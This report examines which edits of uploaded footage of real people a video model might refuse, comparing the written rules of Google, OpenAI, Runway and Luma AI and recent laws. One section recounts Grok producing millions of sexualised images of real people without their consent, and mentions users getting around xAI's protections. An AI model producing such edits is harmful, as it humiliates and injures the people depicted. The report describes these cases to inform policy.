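# Which edits of uploaded footage of real people should a video model refuse

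## What these models can change in footage of a person

In instruction-based video editing, a user gives a generative AI model an existing clip and a request in ordinary language, such as "make it evening" or "have him stand up", and the model returns a new video with that change. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presents Gemini Omni, one of many such models, as a way for people to edit their own videos by conversation. Home videos, news footage and office recordings often show real people, so the companies behind these tools have to decide which changes to a real person they will refuse to make.

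The uploader is the user who supplies the footage and asks for the edit. A depicted person is any identifiable real person in that footage. Someone who films themselves giving a speech and asks for a better background is both the uploader and a depicted person.

### From source clip to edited clip

Many current editors share one basic design, which *SemantiScene-Edit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. An encoder first compresses the source clip into latents, a far smaller grid of numbers that keeps the layout of the video in time and space. In *JoyAI-Video-Edit* (2026), a real-time editor with a very similar design, one latent frame stands for eight frames of video. A multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text, then processes some of the source frames together with the instruction and outputs a fixed number of vectors that describe the requested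 change in terms of this particular scene. It needs both the frames and the text because the system can't carry out "change her shirt to red" until it has located her and the shirt.

A third component, a diffusion transformer, generates the new clip, and it starts from random noise rather than from the old frames. At every step it receives the half-finished new latents with the source latents stacked on them cell by cell, so that each patch of the new video comes with the matching patch of the old one. The vectors from the language model steer the change. Write z for the current state of the new clip, σ for the share of noise in it (1 at the start, 0 at the end) and v for the network's output. One step is then

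z_new = z_old + (σ_new − σ_old) · v(z_old, σ_old; instruction, source)

Because the noise level σ falls with each step, the latents z move gradually from noise towards a finished video. When σ reaches 0, a decoder turns the latents back into frames.

To learn v, the network trains on triplets: a source video, an instruction and the intended edited video. The training program mixes the target's latents y with noise ε, as z = (1 − σ)y + σε, and penalises the squared difference between the network's output and ε − y, the direction from the clean target to the noise. Such triplets rarely occur naturally, because people don't film the same street scene twice with only one pedestrian missing. Chen and colleagues generated more than 1.2 million triplets automatically. For removals, a program erases an object from a real clip, and reversing the pair gives an example of insertion. Bai, Wang and colleagues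 (2025), in *Scaling Instruction-Based Video Editing with a High-Quality Synthetic Dataset*, used over 12,000 GPU-days to make another million. In their pipeline, an image editor changes a single frame, and a video generator then applies the change to the whole clip, using a depth map of the original to preserve the motion.

In the design that Chen and colleagues describe, the model regenerates even the unaltered parts of the footage from noise instead of copying them. The wall, the window and the face resemble the originals because training penalised the network when they did not, so the resemblance can be more or less close. *CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten editors on 626 instructions, each asking for about three changes, and found that some models made stronger edits but also more unwanted changes elsewhere. Scores for preserving the rest of the scene ranged from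 58.0 to 92.7. The best model completed an edit both as asked and realistically about 57% of the time, and the best open model about 30%. A request to change only the background can therefore also slightly change the person's face.

### What the real footage adds

An edited clip starts with a real person, place and event, whereas a model working from text alone has to generate all three. The face and voice belong to someone the viewer may know, and the event may be on record. A viewer who checks these details will find that they are real and may not check anything else.

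Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) concluded that a clip of a woman firing on robbers from her car was apparently a digital remake of a road-rage shooting in South Florida in June 2021. The remake replaced the original gunman, a man, with somebody else's likeness and left the scene much as it was. Reusing real words can also make a fake more credible. Another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) found that AI had produced a video in which US Vice President JD Vance asks for "another chance" and says that "things are bad". Vance really had asked for "another chance" at a summit, so anyone who searched for the phrase could have found a real event.

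It is less clear than these cases suggest how much the unaltered footage helps a fake pass as real. *FakeParts* (Brison, Daiboo and colleagues, 2025) argues that local changes to authentic video are especially deceptive because viewers carry their trust in the untouched part over to the altered part. In its study, 80 people labelled 20 clips each. The abstract reports a drop in accuracy of over 30%, but the averages in the results are closer together: viewers recognised 77% of fully generated clips and 70% of partly altered ones. Accuracy varied more with the type of alteration. Viewers caught 98% of clips with a changed visual style, 61% of face swaps and 59% of clips from which a program had erased an object.

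*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok, 2024) describes a slower effect, in which people who look back at an edited picture or video come to remember the edit instead of the event. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers recognised 43% of clips generated from text alone and 49% of real clips whose edges a model had extended. This difference is weak evidence against the idea that edited footage deceives because it looks better, since the clips were silent and each technique supplied only six. Viewers caught the extended clips 61% of the time when they showed nature and 32% when they showed historical scenes, which fits the view that edited footage deceives largely because its context is familiar.

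Once a clip has circulated, neither people nor software can reliably tell whether it was manipulated. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) showed 22 clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, who flagged 44.5% of the manipulated ones. The specialists did no better than the students. They also ran 18 automatic detectors on videos compressed as social platforms compress them. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. A provider knows at the time of the request that the footage is being altered, because it has both the original and the instruction.

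### Kinds of edit

Wu and colleagues sort edits by what changes in the picture: subject, background, camera, style, motion, position and special effects. Sorting them by what changes about the person is more useful for deciding what to refuse. Seven classes of this kind cover most requests, though one request can fall into two.

Edits of look and setting leave the depicted person's words and deeds alone. They change colour, light, visual style, background, camera angle or costume.

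Video models can remove people or objects from footage, or insert them. *Edit in Sync* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes AVE, a model that does both in picture and sound together. It can delete a person along with their voice, or add someone from a reference photograph and a voice sample. Even a harmless-looking removal can matter later. Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok describe a hypothetical case in which a camera app automatically removes bystanders from a photograph, the scene turns out to be relevant to a crime, and the photographer gives false testimony that matches the picture.

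An action edit changes what a depicted person appears to do. It can be as small as a turn of the head, and it includes changes to facial expression, since a smirk added to a condolence speech alters what the speaker seems to mean. Open models made such edits badly until very recently. In *Improving and Expanding Video Editing Capabilities Without Videos*, Xie, Jia and colleagues (2026) improved three of them using only still images. Each model was trained on single images, treated as one-frame videos, with guidance from an image editor, and the skill carried over to whole clips. One model's combined score for actions, expressions and body movements, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 1.17 to 3.33. The smallest of the three needed 20 GPU-hours of training. A model's present weakness at action edits is therefore a poor safeguard, because further training can remove it quickly.

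A speech edit changes the words that a depicted person appears to say, by altering the voice, the lip movement or both. *FacEDiT* (2025) separates three techniques: animating a still portrait from recorded speech, moving the lips in an existing video to follow new audio, and changing a few words while leaving the rest of the clip as it was. *EditYourself* (Flynn, Paier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits video through its transcript, where the user adds, deletes or retimes words. To fit the lips to new audio, the system adds noise only inside a box around the lower face and regenerates that region. It keeps the original latents outside the box, so most of what the viewer sees is the recorded performance. When the user inserts new sentences, the system also has to generate head and body movement to go with them. The intended uses are everyday ones, such as correcting fumbled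 lines and outdated facts, removing filler words and making versions in other languages. Altering speech doesn't always require a generative model. Full Fact's *Viral clip edited to misrepresent Obama's views on democratic ideals* (2026) describes a video that changed the meaning of a real speech by splicing pieces of it together.

Replacement puts one person in another's place. Yuan and colleagues designed AVE to swap a person's appearance and vocal timbre while keeping the original movements, speech timing and background sound, so the new person appears to have done and said what the filmed person did. Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts* advertises a similar function, in which a character from a still image takes over the motion and dialogue of the person in the video. Both the person removed and the person inserted can be real.

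Sexualised edits undress a person or show them in a sexual pose or act. Technically, they are like any other change of clothing or action and differ only in content. Bai and colleagues used an automated judge to discard pornographic examples from their training set, but users can still ask for such edits.

Extending a clip adds seconds that no camera recorded. According to Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, the model uses the end of the existing clip as context and edits some of its final frames to smooth the join, so some of the recorded footage changes too. The user chooses what happens in the new seconds. If the recording ends with a man standing at a shop door, the extension can show him going in and coming out with a bag, which affects his reputation in the same way as an action edit.

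### Uploader, depicted person and audience

The uploader wants the clip they asked for, promptly and without having to explain why. Their interests include expression, humour, paid work and privacy, and they often own the recording.

A person shown in footage has an interest in not appearing to say or do things they never said or did, and in keeping their face, voice and body out of uses they would reject. That interest does not always count against an edit, since a speaker may want their own stumbles removed and a stranger in the background may prefer to be edited out.

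The audience, meaning everyone who later sees the clip, wants to know what really happened but also benefits from satire and from speeches in a language they understand. They also need to be able to believe genuine footage, but viewers already mistake some of it for fake. The rate was about 24% in the study by Brison and colleagues, a third in that by Liu and colleagues and 36% in that by Sarfraz and colleagues.

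Of the three parties, only the uploader is there when the request arrives.

### Wrong refusals, misses and ten sample requests

A tool that refuses some edits can block a permitted edit, which is a wrong refusal (a false positive), or carry out a forbidden one, which is a miss (a false negative). Both errors can occur whether the filter acts before or after the model runs. A wrong refusal mainly harms the uploader, while a miss mainly harms the depicted person and the audience.

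Both terms depend on a rule about which edits are allowed. Blocking a lecturer's request to dub their own lecture is correct if the rule forbids all speech edits, but it is a wrong refusal if the rule lets people edit their own speech. A failed attempt, such as an edit meant to make someone sit down that leaves them standing, does not count as a refusal.

Rules can be compared by applying them to the same ten requests. Two of the requests concern a senator, who is a public figure: someone whose public role makes comment on them a matter of general interest. Providers differ on who counts as a public figure.

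| Short name | What the uploader asks for | Depicted person | Class of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour grade | Warmer colours in the uploader's own clip | Uploader | Look and setting |
| Astronaut suit | An astronaut suit in place of the uploader's clothes | Uploader | Look and setting |
| Spanish dub | The uploader's own speech in Spanish, with lips to match | Uploader | Speech edit |
| Passer-by | The removal of a stranger from the background | Stranger | Removal |
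| Birthday joke | A friend telling a birthday joke that the friend never told | Friend | Speech edit |
| Resignation | A colleague who appears to resign | Colleague | Speech edit |
| Singing senator | A senator who bursts into song, in an obvious parody | Public figure | Speech and action edit |
| False withdrawal | A senator's real speech, altered to announce a withdrawal that never happened | Public figure | Speech edit |
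| Stone-thrower | A protester in news footage who now throws a stone | Protester | Action edit |
| Undressing | An acquaintance without clothes | Acquaintance | Sexualised edit |

The table has no separate rows for replacement and extension because they can produce several of the same results. For example, an uploader could also get the stone-thrower by asking the model to extend the footage of the march by five seconds.

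The requests leave out some facts that a provider could not learn from the clip, such as whether the friend knows about the joke or who will eventually see the edited video of the colleague resigning. The wording may not help either, since a user could write "Make her say she is leaving" for an office farewell party sketch or for a forgery meant for her manager.

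## What deployed video tools allow and refuse

A provider can stop an edit by leaving the function out of the tool, or by forbidding the edit in its terms and enforcing the ban with filters, user reports and account suspensions. A written ban does not show how the tool behaves, since the tool can still miss banned edits and refuse allowed ones. This section compares the written rules of Google, OpenAI, Runway and Luma AI. Three other well-known video models, ByteDance's Seedance, Kuaishou's Kling and xAI's Grok Imagine, have their own rules, which may differ.

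### Google's limits on Gemini Omni

Google does not let Gemini Omni users edit speech in uploaded footage. Its developer guide for the model, which still described version 1.1 in late October 2026, lists voice editing as unsupported. Users also cannot extend an uploaded video of someone talking to add more dialogue, although the model will continue the scene if the person stays silent. The model can add speech when it extends a video that it generated itself. Users cannot upload a sound recording as a reference, and the model ignores the sound in reference videos, so neither can be used to add a real person's voice.

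Action edits face no such limit. One of the guide's sample prompts adds a cat that jumps onto a man's lap and has him begin to pet it, and another puts a fashionable hat on a person. Gemini Omni can therefore change what a person does in a clip but not what they say. The guide gives no reason for the difference, and it describes the bar on added dialogue as current, so Google may lift it.

The Gemini app has the same gap as the developer interface. In August 2026, Google's help page *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* described avatars, digital doubles that users set up of themselves, as the way to make new content with their own voice and likeness. An avatar doesn't help a lecturer who wants to correct a sentence in an existing recording.

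The developer guide also excludes uploading and editing images that contain "certain recognizable people". Google does not define the phrase, and the rule mentions only images. It might also apply to a clip of a well-known senator, since a video is a series of images. But the same list has separate entries for images and videos, so it is just as plausible that Google meant only still pictures.

Where the uploader lives matters more than who is in the clip. Users in the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom cannot edit or extend uploaded videos, though they can edit videos the model made. They also cannot upload and edit images of minors. The app's help page also lists "some US states", without naming them, among the areas without video uploads. These limits protect people haphazardly, since an uploader in Tokyo can alter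 footage of a woman on a Paris street that an uploader in Paris cannot.

Google applies general rules to the edits that remain. According to the help page, users must have the rights to the images they upload, respect other people's copyright and privacy, and not make or share videos to deceive, harass or harm anyone. They also accept Google's general Prohibited Use Policy, and can lose their accounts if they violate it. The page does not explicitly require the depicted person's consent, although respecting that person's privacy rights may require it. Filters check the prompt and the finished video, with settings that vary by region. Every generated video also carries an invisible watermark called SynthID, which is a form of provenance data (a watermark or signed metadata that shows that AI made or altered a video).

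Version 1.2 of the model followed on 5 November 2026. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), a summary of the release, lists 15-second generation and editing, stronger consistency and a 30% lower price. The 15-second limit probably replaces the ten-second cap on uploads in the guide to version 1.1. The summary lists no change to voice editing, added dialogue, recognisable people or regions. This is weak evidence that the rules stayed the same, because a summary about speed and price might omit them. The limits of version 1.1 are therefore only a reasonable guess for version 1.2.

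### How Sora's upload rules changed

Within sixteen months, OpenAI tried three rules for uploads of people to its video model Sora. The model's first public version, released on 9 December 2024, could extend, remix and blend a user's own clips. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which describes the model and its safeguards, calls the use of a real person's photo or video as a starting point "a vector of potential misuse". Before the release, outside testers had found that harmless uploads could become sexual, violent or deceptive videos, and that the filters needed strengthening. But artists valued the feature. OpenAI opened it to a subset of users as a "likeness pilot", watched them closely and excluded uploads that showed minors. In a letter posted on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI described the first users with access as "a small group".

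Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025, was more realistic, added sound, and had a much stricter rule. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the launch version did not support video-to-video generation, so nobody could use it to edit uploaded footage. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photorealistic pictures of people and refused to generate public figures from text. Real people could appear only through a feature called cameo, in which users recorded their own likeness and decided who could use it.

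Under the third rule, which OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced on 23 March 2026, users could turn photos of family and friends into videos after an attestation, the uploader's unverified statement that the people depicted had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with characters (formerly called cameos). This makes sense because the depicted person decided whether to allow a character, while someone else made the attestation. Filters were stricter still for pictures of children and people who looked young. The videos always carried a watermark when shared. The announcement describes only photos, so even Sora's most permissive rule on other people did not clearly extend to existing footage of them.

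According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April 2026, 34 days after the announcement, and the API, which let other companies' software use the model, was set to close on 24 September 2026. The closure is little evidence of whether attestation worked, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* attributes it to wider cuts to side projects that used too much server capacity.

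Sora may return under another owner's rules. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report, OpenAI was negotiating in October 2026 with a startup that makes AI video tools for filmmakers. Its founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former head, Bill Peebles. The startup would adapt the model and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive shares. They had not agreed whether the startup would get the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that holds the weights can retrain the model and replace the filters around it, so OpenAI's old upload rules would not automatically carry over.

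### Consent clauses at OpenAI, Runway and Luma AI

Providers that let users alter footage of other people usually require those people's consent, but they differ on which edits need it. OpenAI's broadest rule, dated 22 July 2025, is in *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025). It prohibits users from editing images or videos of any real individual "without their explicit consent", with no exception for harmless edits. Taken literally, the rule requires someone who wants warmer colours in a wedding video to get consent from every recognisable guest.

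The same page sets a looser rule for pictures generated from text. OpenAI's image model could depict many public figures unless they filled in a form to object, whereas edits of real pictures required them to opt in. OpenAI wrote the page for users of ChatGPT and Sora, and since Sora closed, it is unclear how much of the part on video still applies.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, contain a narrower clause that forbids using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This clause allows the wedding video, because nobody watching would be misled about what happened, but forbids a secretly altered resignation. The policies also forbid defamation, harassment, impersonation, fraud, political campaigning and election interference. OpenAI's list of changes for this version does not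 mention likeness, so the clause is probably older.

A third OpenAI text, *Service terms* (2026), is a week older and omits the test of authenticity. Updated on 13 November 2026, it forbids users to reproduce the likeness of any person from an uploaded image or video without "express consent and all necessary rights". It is unclear whether a change of colour reproduces a likeness when the model regenerates every face in the clip. If it does, the service terms are about as strict as the rule of July 2025. Users have to comply with both current documents, so the milder wording of the usage policies may make no practical difference. The terms also still contain a passage on the Sora feed and Sora cameos, seven months after both disappeared, so a recent update does not mean that OpenAI has revised every clause.

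Runway, which sells AI video tools to filmmakers, has the shortest rule. As of 11 May 2026, it prohibited "use of an image, video, or audio of another person without their permission", according to *Prohibition on Real Person Likeness Without Permission*, a record from ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms. The ban applies to the upload itself, whatever the user does with it. ConductAtlas notes that Runway does not define permission or say whether implied permission is enough. For example, a friend who smiles and waves at the camera has arguably agreed to be filmed, but hardly to every later edit.

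ConductAtlas describes a second Runway clause, which forbids fake videos of real people that are meant to make viewers think they are real. The clause applies even when the person shown has given permission. If a colleague agreed to appear in a forged resignation meant to fool their employer, the video would satisfy the permission rule but still break this one. The clause protects the audience, whom consent clauses leave out. ConductAtlas notes that it depends on the user's intent to deceive, which is hard to establish.

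According to Runway's *Usage Policy* (2026), last updated on 6 March, automated systems and human reviewers check both inputs and outputs. Users who lose their account can appeal. In November 2026 the company revised its rules because they no longer matched what its filters did. gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026) reports that Runway now expressly permits the violence of ordinary fiction, such as sword fights, shootouts and horror scenes. Filmmakers had apparently complained that the filters were unpredictable. The company also gave users a way to report wrong refusals and violations the filters missed. The article mentions no change to the rule on real people and lists non-consensual scenarios among the unchanged limits.

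Luma AI Ltd., which runs a platform for generating videos and images, has the most detailed consent rules. Its *Content Policy* (2026), dated 4 April, does not mention Dream Machine or Ray, the better-known video models of the US company Luma AI, and so may not govern them. Users may upload pictures only of themselves or of people who have given "explicit, informed consent" to the use of their likeness on the platform. This is stricter than Runway's standard, because people have to know roughly what the tool does before they can agree to it. The policy was evidently written for still pictures, since it refers to uploaded images that the platform animates or restyles, but its general clauses also cover video and voice.

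Luma AI is also the only one of the four whose policy names false words and false actions together. It forbids putting real people's faces or voices into invented scenarios that misrepresent "their words or actions", unless those people consent. The platform has functions that make people in a picture hug or kiss, which users may apply only to themselves and to people who have explicitly agreed.

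Despite these differences, the current rules of all three companies leave it to the uploader to obtain consent. By using Luma AI's platform, users declare that they have it. The company requires documented consent only for sexualised content, and its policy does not specify who would examine the document. Sora's characters feature came closer to verified consent, meaning consent that the system checks with the depicted person. That feature is no longer available, and OpenAI's current general rules contain no replacement for it.

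### Public figures, satire and the dead

Runway's consent rule applies to everyone, so politicians get the same control over edited footage as private people. ConductAtlas notes that the rule has no exception for journalism or the public interest and may block documentaries and parody that the law would protect. Luma AI mentions celebrities and public figures but treats them like private individuals. It also bans impersonating political figures to deceive the public about politics.

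None of the rules discussed so far contains an express exception for satire, though the wording of some leaves room for it. OpenAI's usage policies may permit a parody in which a senator bursts into an absurd song, because it is unlikely to "confuse authenticity", but its service terms do not. One clause of Luma AI's policy forbids using pictures of public figures, uploaded without permission, in content that viewers could mistake for real events or that shows the person in a false, defamatory or harmful light. An obvious parody might not violate that clause, but the clause just before it limits all uploads to people who have consented, which rules out parodies of anyone who has not.

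Sora, now discontinued, was stricter. In 2024 OpenAI's software rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures. By March 2026 Sora blocked depictions of public figures unless they appeared through their own characters, so people could use it to make fun of a politician only if the politician consented. OpenAI's current usage policies contain no such rule and do not distinguish public figures from other people.

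Sora 2 launched without a settled rule for depicting people who have died and so cannot consent. Its system card promised to block real people outside the cameo feature, yet users were soon making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI paused these videos in October 2025 after King's daughter, Bernice A. King, objected to demeaning depictions. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) describes the general rule the company then adopted. OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but authorised representatives and estates could ask it to stop the use of a person's likeness. Historical figures could thus be depicted by default, whereas living people had to opt in.

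OpenAI's current general rules, Luma AI's policy and Google's two pages on Gemini Omni do not mention the dead. This omission matters more for editing than for generating from text, because much archive footage shows people who have died. A consent rule, applied literally, would stop a family from brightening a film of a grandfather who died in 1980, while a rule that protected only the living would let anyone alter the film to make him say things he never said.

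### Minors

All four companies forbid sexualising children. They have far fewer rules on ordinary footage of children, although children appear in a large share of home videos. Sora's first version excluded children from the likeness pilot, and Sora later accepted pictures of them under stricter filters. Google excludes uploaded images of minors only in Europe, where it has switched off all video uploads.

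Elsewhere, only the general rules apply to a parent who wants to improve the lighting in a video of a child's birthday party. Luma AI requires the explicit and informed consent of the people in the picture. Its policy does not specify how a young child can consent, or whether a parent can consent on the child's behalf. The parent would presumably need to ask the other guests' parents as well.

### The rules side by side

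In the table below, "not covered" means that the rules described above do not settle the case, though a provider's general terms or filters may.

| Rules | Private people | Public figures | Minors | The dead | Speech edits | Form of consent | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini Omni 1.1 (help page of August 2026, guide of October 2026) | Allowed unless the video deceives, harasses, harms or infringes rights | No images of "certain recognizable people"; video not covered | No uploaded images in the EEA, Switzerland and UK | Not covered | Not available for uploaded footage | Rights to the upload; none expressly from the depicted person | Not covered |
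| OpenAI: Sora in March 2026 (closed) | Photos allowed with consent | Only through their own characters | Stricter filters | Allowed until an estate objects | Not covered | Attestation, or the person's own character | Not covered |
| OpenAI: general rules of November 2026 | Consent needed to reproduce a likeness or where authenticity is in doubt | Same as private people | No sexualisation | Not covered | Same as other edits; the rule names voice | Express consent, no set form | No exception; some room in the usage policies |
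| Runway: policy of March 2026 | Only with permission | Same as private people | No sexualisation | Not covered | Same as other edits; the rule names audio | Permission, undefined | No exception |
| Luma AI: policy of April 2026 | Only with explicit, informed consent | Same, and no deceptive impersonation of politicians | No sexual content; who consents is not covered | Not covered | No misrepresented words without consent | The uploader's declaration; documents for sexualised content | No exception; clauses conflict |

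Google is the only provider in the table that decides mainly by the kind of edit. The others first consider whose consent the uploader has, and give the kind of edit little or no weight.

### Ten requests under two sets of rules

Among the tools still available, Gemini Omni and Runway contrast most clearly. The next table applies their written rules to the ten sample requests, assuming that the uploader is in a region where Google accepts video uploads and that the clip is short enough.

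| Request | Gemini Omni | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Colour grade | Allowed | Allowed |
| Astronaut suit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Spanish dub | Not available | Allowed |
| Passer-by | Allowed | Forbidden without the stranger's permission |
| Birthday joke | Not available | Allowed if the friend has given permission |
| Resignation | Not available | Allowed with the colleague's permission, unless it is meant to deceive |
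| Singing senator | Not available with a new voice; no answer for a silent version | Forbidden without the senator's permission |
| False withdrawal | Not available, and forbidden as deception | Forbidden |
| Stone-thrower | Forbidden if meant to deceive or harm; otherwise no clear answer | Forbidden without the protester's permission |
| Undressing | Forbidden as harassment or harm; no answer if the acquaintance agreed | Forbidden without permission; no answer if the acquaintance agreed |

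Gemini Omni and Runway treat the Spanish dub and the removal of the passer-by in opposite ways, though both are among the most harmless requests in the list. Gemini Omni lacks the function needed for the dub, so lecturers cannot dub even their own lectures. Runway's rule allows the dub but stops the lecturer from removing a stranger who walked through the shot, because the upload shows another person who has not given permission. The lecturer would have to find the stranger and ask, although Runway's rule does not require permission to leave the footage online unedited.

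Runway's rule can be read more generously in two ways, though nothing in the clause confirms either. Someone who crosses a public square in front of a camera might count as having given implied permission, or removing someone from the footage might not count as "use" of that person.

Gemini Omni refuses to make both the harmless birthday joke and the forged resignation. Runway's rule can distinguish them, at least on paper, because it depends on what the friend and the colleague have agreed to. But if the joke is a surprise, the uploader can't ask the friend for permission without spoiling it, so only jokes the friend already knows about comply with the rule. A better-defined permission clause could let friends consent in advance to a type of edit without knowing the exact words.

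The largest gap in Google's rules concerns the edit that makes a protester throw a stone. The edit adds no speech, and the protester is probably not "recognizable" in the guide's sense, though that sense is unclear. Only the general duty not to deceive, harass or harm could rule the edit out, and that depends on what the uploader intends to do with the video. The same few seconds could be used in a feature film about a riot or in a false accusation on social media. OpenAI gave a very similar example in its December 2024 system card, where a protest scene can be legitimate creative work but becomes disinformation when someone presents it as a current event. OpenAI concluded that it was neither practical nor advisable to prevent every video whose harm depends on context. Runway's permission rule doesn't depend on context, but it would require a filmmaker who has licensed old news footage to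 get the agreement of each recognisable person in the crowd.

Gemini Omni cannot make the video of the singing senator because it cannot supply the voice, and Runway's rule lets the senator block it. Gemini Omni can technically make a silent version in which the senator dances through a budget speech, since that edits only the action. Whether Google allows it depends on whether the senator is one of the "certain recognizable people" and whether that rule applies to video. OpenAI's usage policies might allow the song, since nobody would take it for a real speech. But the ban on political campaigning would apply if the uploader meant the video to win votes for the senator's opponent, even if it was obviously a joke.

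## Edits that nearly everyone agrees should be refused

Google and Runway both forbid edits that undress an acquaintance who has not agreed. Few people would dispute that a model should refuse these edits, as well as any sexualised edit of a minor and edits made to defraud someone.

People who agree on these cases still disagree about most others. Some want providers to switch off certain kinds of edit for everyone, as Google does with speech in uploaded footage. Some want the person shown to decide, and others would refuse only edits that harm or deceive.

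### Why the three views agree

Undressing someone in a video without their agreement is a plain violation to anyone who thinks the depicted person should decide. Those who judge by harm also object, because a fake nude humiliates the woman it shows even if every colleague who sees it knows it is fake. A watermark therefore does not repair the damage. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, describes such material as "sexual violence and abuse" and lists lasting psychological harm among its effects. Providers can switch the edit off altogether with little loss to users, because hardly anyone needs a general video tool that undresses people. They can also recognise the edit from the picture without guessing at the uploader's intentions.

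A child cannot validly consent to a sexualised edit, and a parent cannot consent on the child's behalf. EU law follows this reasoning. It exempts intimate images of adults who have explicitly consented, but the only exception for child sexual abuse material is a defence under national law. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting such material, explains that this defence can cover criminal investigations and authorised tests of AI systems.

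Fraud is harder to fit into a rule about consent. Suppose an uploader alters a finance manager's recorded message so that the manager appears to tell staff to pay invoices into a new account. A consent rule would block this edit because the manager has not agreed, and so would switching off speech edits. Neither would stop an uploader from adding a limp to a video of themselves to support an insurance claim. The only person shown has consented, no words have changed, and the insurer being defrauded is not in the clip. Refusing this edit requires an extra rule against deception, such as the one Runway has.

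Agreement that tools should refuse fraud also does little to help a provider recognise it, because a trainer who teaches staff to spot scams might request the same altered message as a scammer. The white paper *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI Generated Content across the EU* (2025) warns that AI-powered scams increasingly target older adults. Meta prohibits scams that use a famous person's image without permission. But the company enforces this rule on individual posts only when a case reaches it for closer review, according to *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation.

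### The Grok undressing episode

In early 2026, users of the social network X used its new image-editing feature to have Grok, xAI's AI system, turn pictures of real people into sexualised images, including nudes, without those people's consent. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes a report, which it does not name, that estimated the output at 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

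The estimate covers all sexualised images, so it doesn't show how many were nudes or how many depicted identifiable people who had not consented. Even if only a tenth were non-consensual nudes, Grok would have made about 27,000 of them a day.

In February 2026, 61 data protection and privacy authorities warned in a joint statement that AI image and video tools built into social media had enabled non-consensual intimate imagery and defamatory depictions. In May, EU lawmakers and member states agreed to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok.

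Minnesota enacted its own ban the same month, by 197 votes to 1. The law bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photo does not show them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. xAI sued on free-speech grounds. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in September, but an appeals court put it on hold on 2 October 2026 while the case continues.

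xAI's own rules already prohibited users from undressing real people, and the company told the court that its image tool, Grok Imagine, had "rigorous protections" against it. It had also begun to sue users who, it alleged, got around those protections. Yet the state law still changed the product. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI disabled "nudification capability" for users in Minnesota and that its moderation of their image-editing prompts rose by more than 10%. Some of the additional interventions may have caught forbidden edits that Grok used to miss. Others may have hit consensual images, or harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones. xAI's figure does not separate them, so it cannot serve as a rate of wrong refusals.

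### What the law requires of tools

Since 2 December 2026, an EU ban has applied to AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the text of the law, which makes a provider liable if its system exists to produce such material, as a nudification app does. A provider of a general tool is liable if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An editor that accepts footage of real people and can change their clothes will usually meet the first condition, so its provider's liability depends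 on the safeguards.

The European Union's examples of these safeguards are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent forbidden edits or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider is therefore not automatically in breach if one forbidden edit gets through, but it must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The law does not specify what share of forbidden edits the safeguards must stop. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material, so generating a nude by accident does not break it.

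A company may still offer a tool for intimate images of consenting adults, but the EU expects it to collect the depicted person's consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it. An attestation of consent would hardly meet this standard. Minnesota's law appears stricter. xAI objected in its complaint that the law can hold providers responsible despite their safeguards and can cover some consensual imagery.

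Fines under the EU ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* (2026). The Commission has published draft guidelines on applying the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so some borderline cases are still unsettled.

### What the law requires of platforms

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, signed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate imagery of people without their consent, including AI-generated deepfakes. Platforms must remove such material within 48 hours of being notified. The United Kingdom also allows 48 hours, and India allows 24 hours from a complaint.

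A removal deadline helps only after somebody has found the image and reported it, and strangers can copy a video many times in two days. But a ban on tools, as INHOPE points out, does not remove anything already online.

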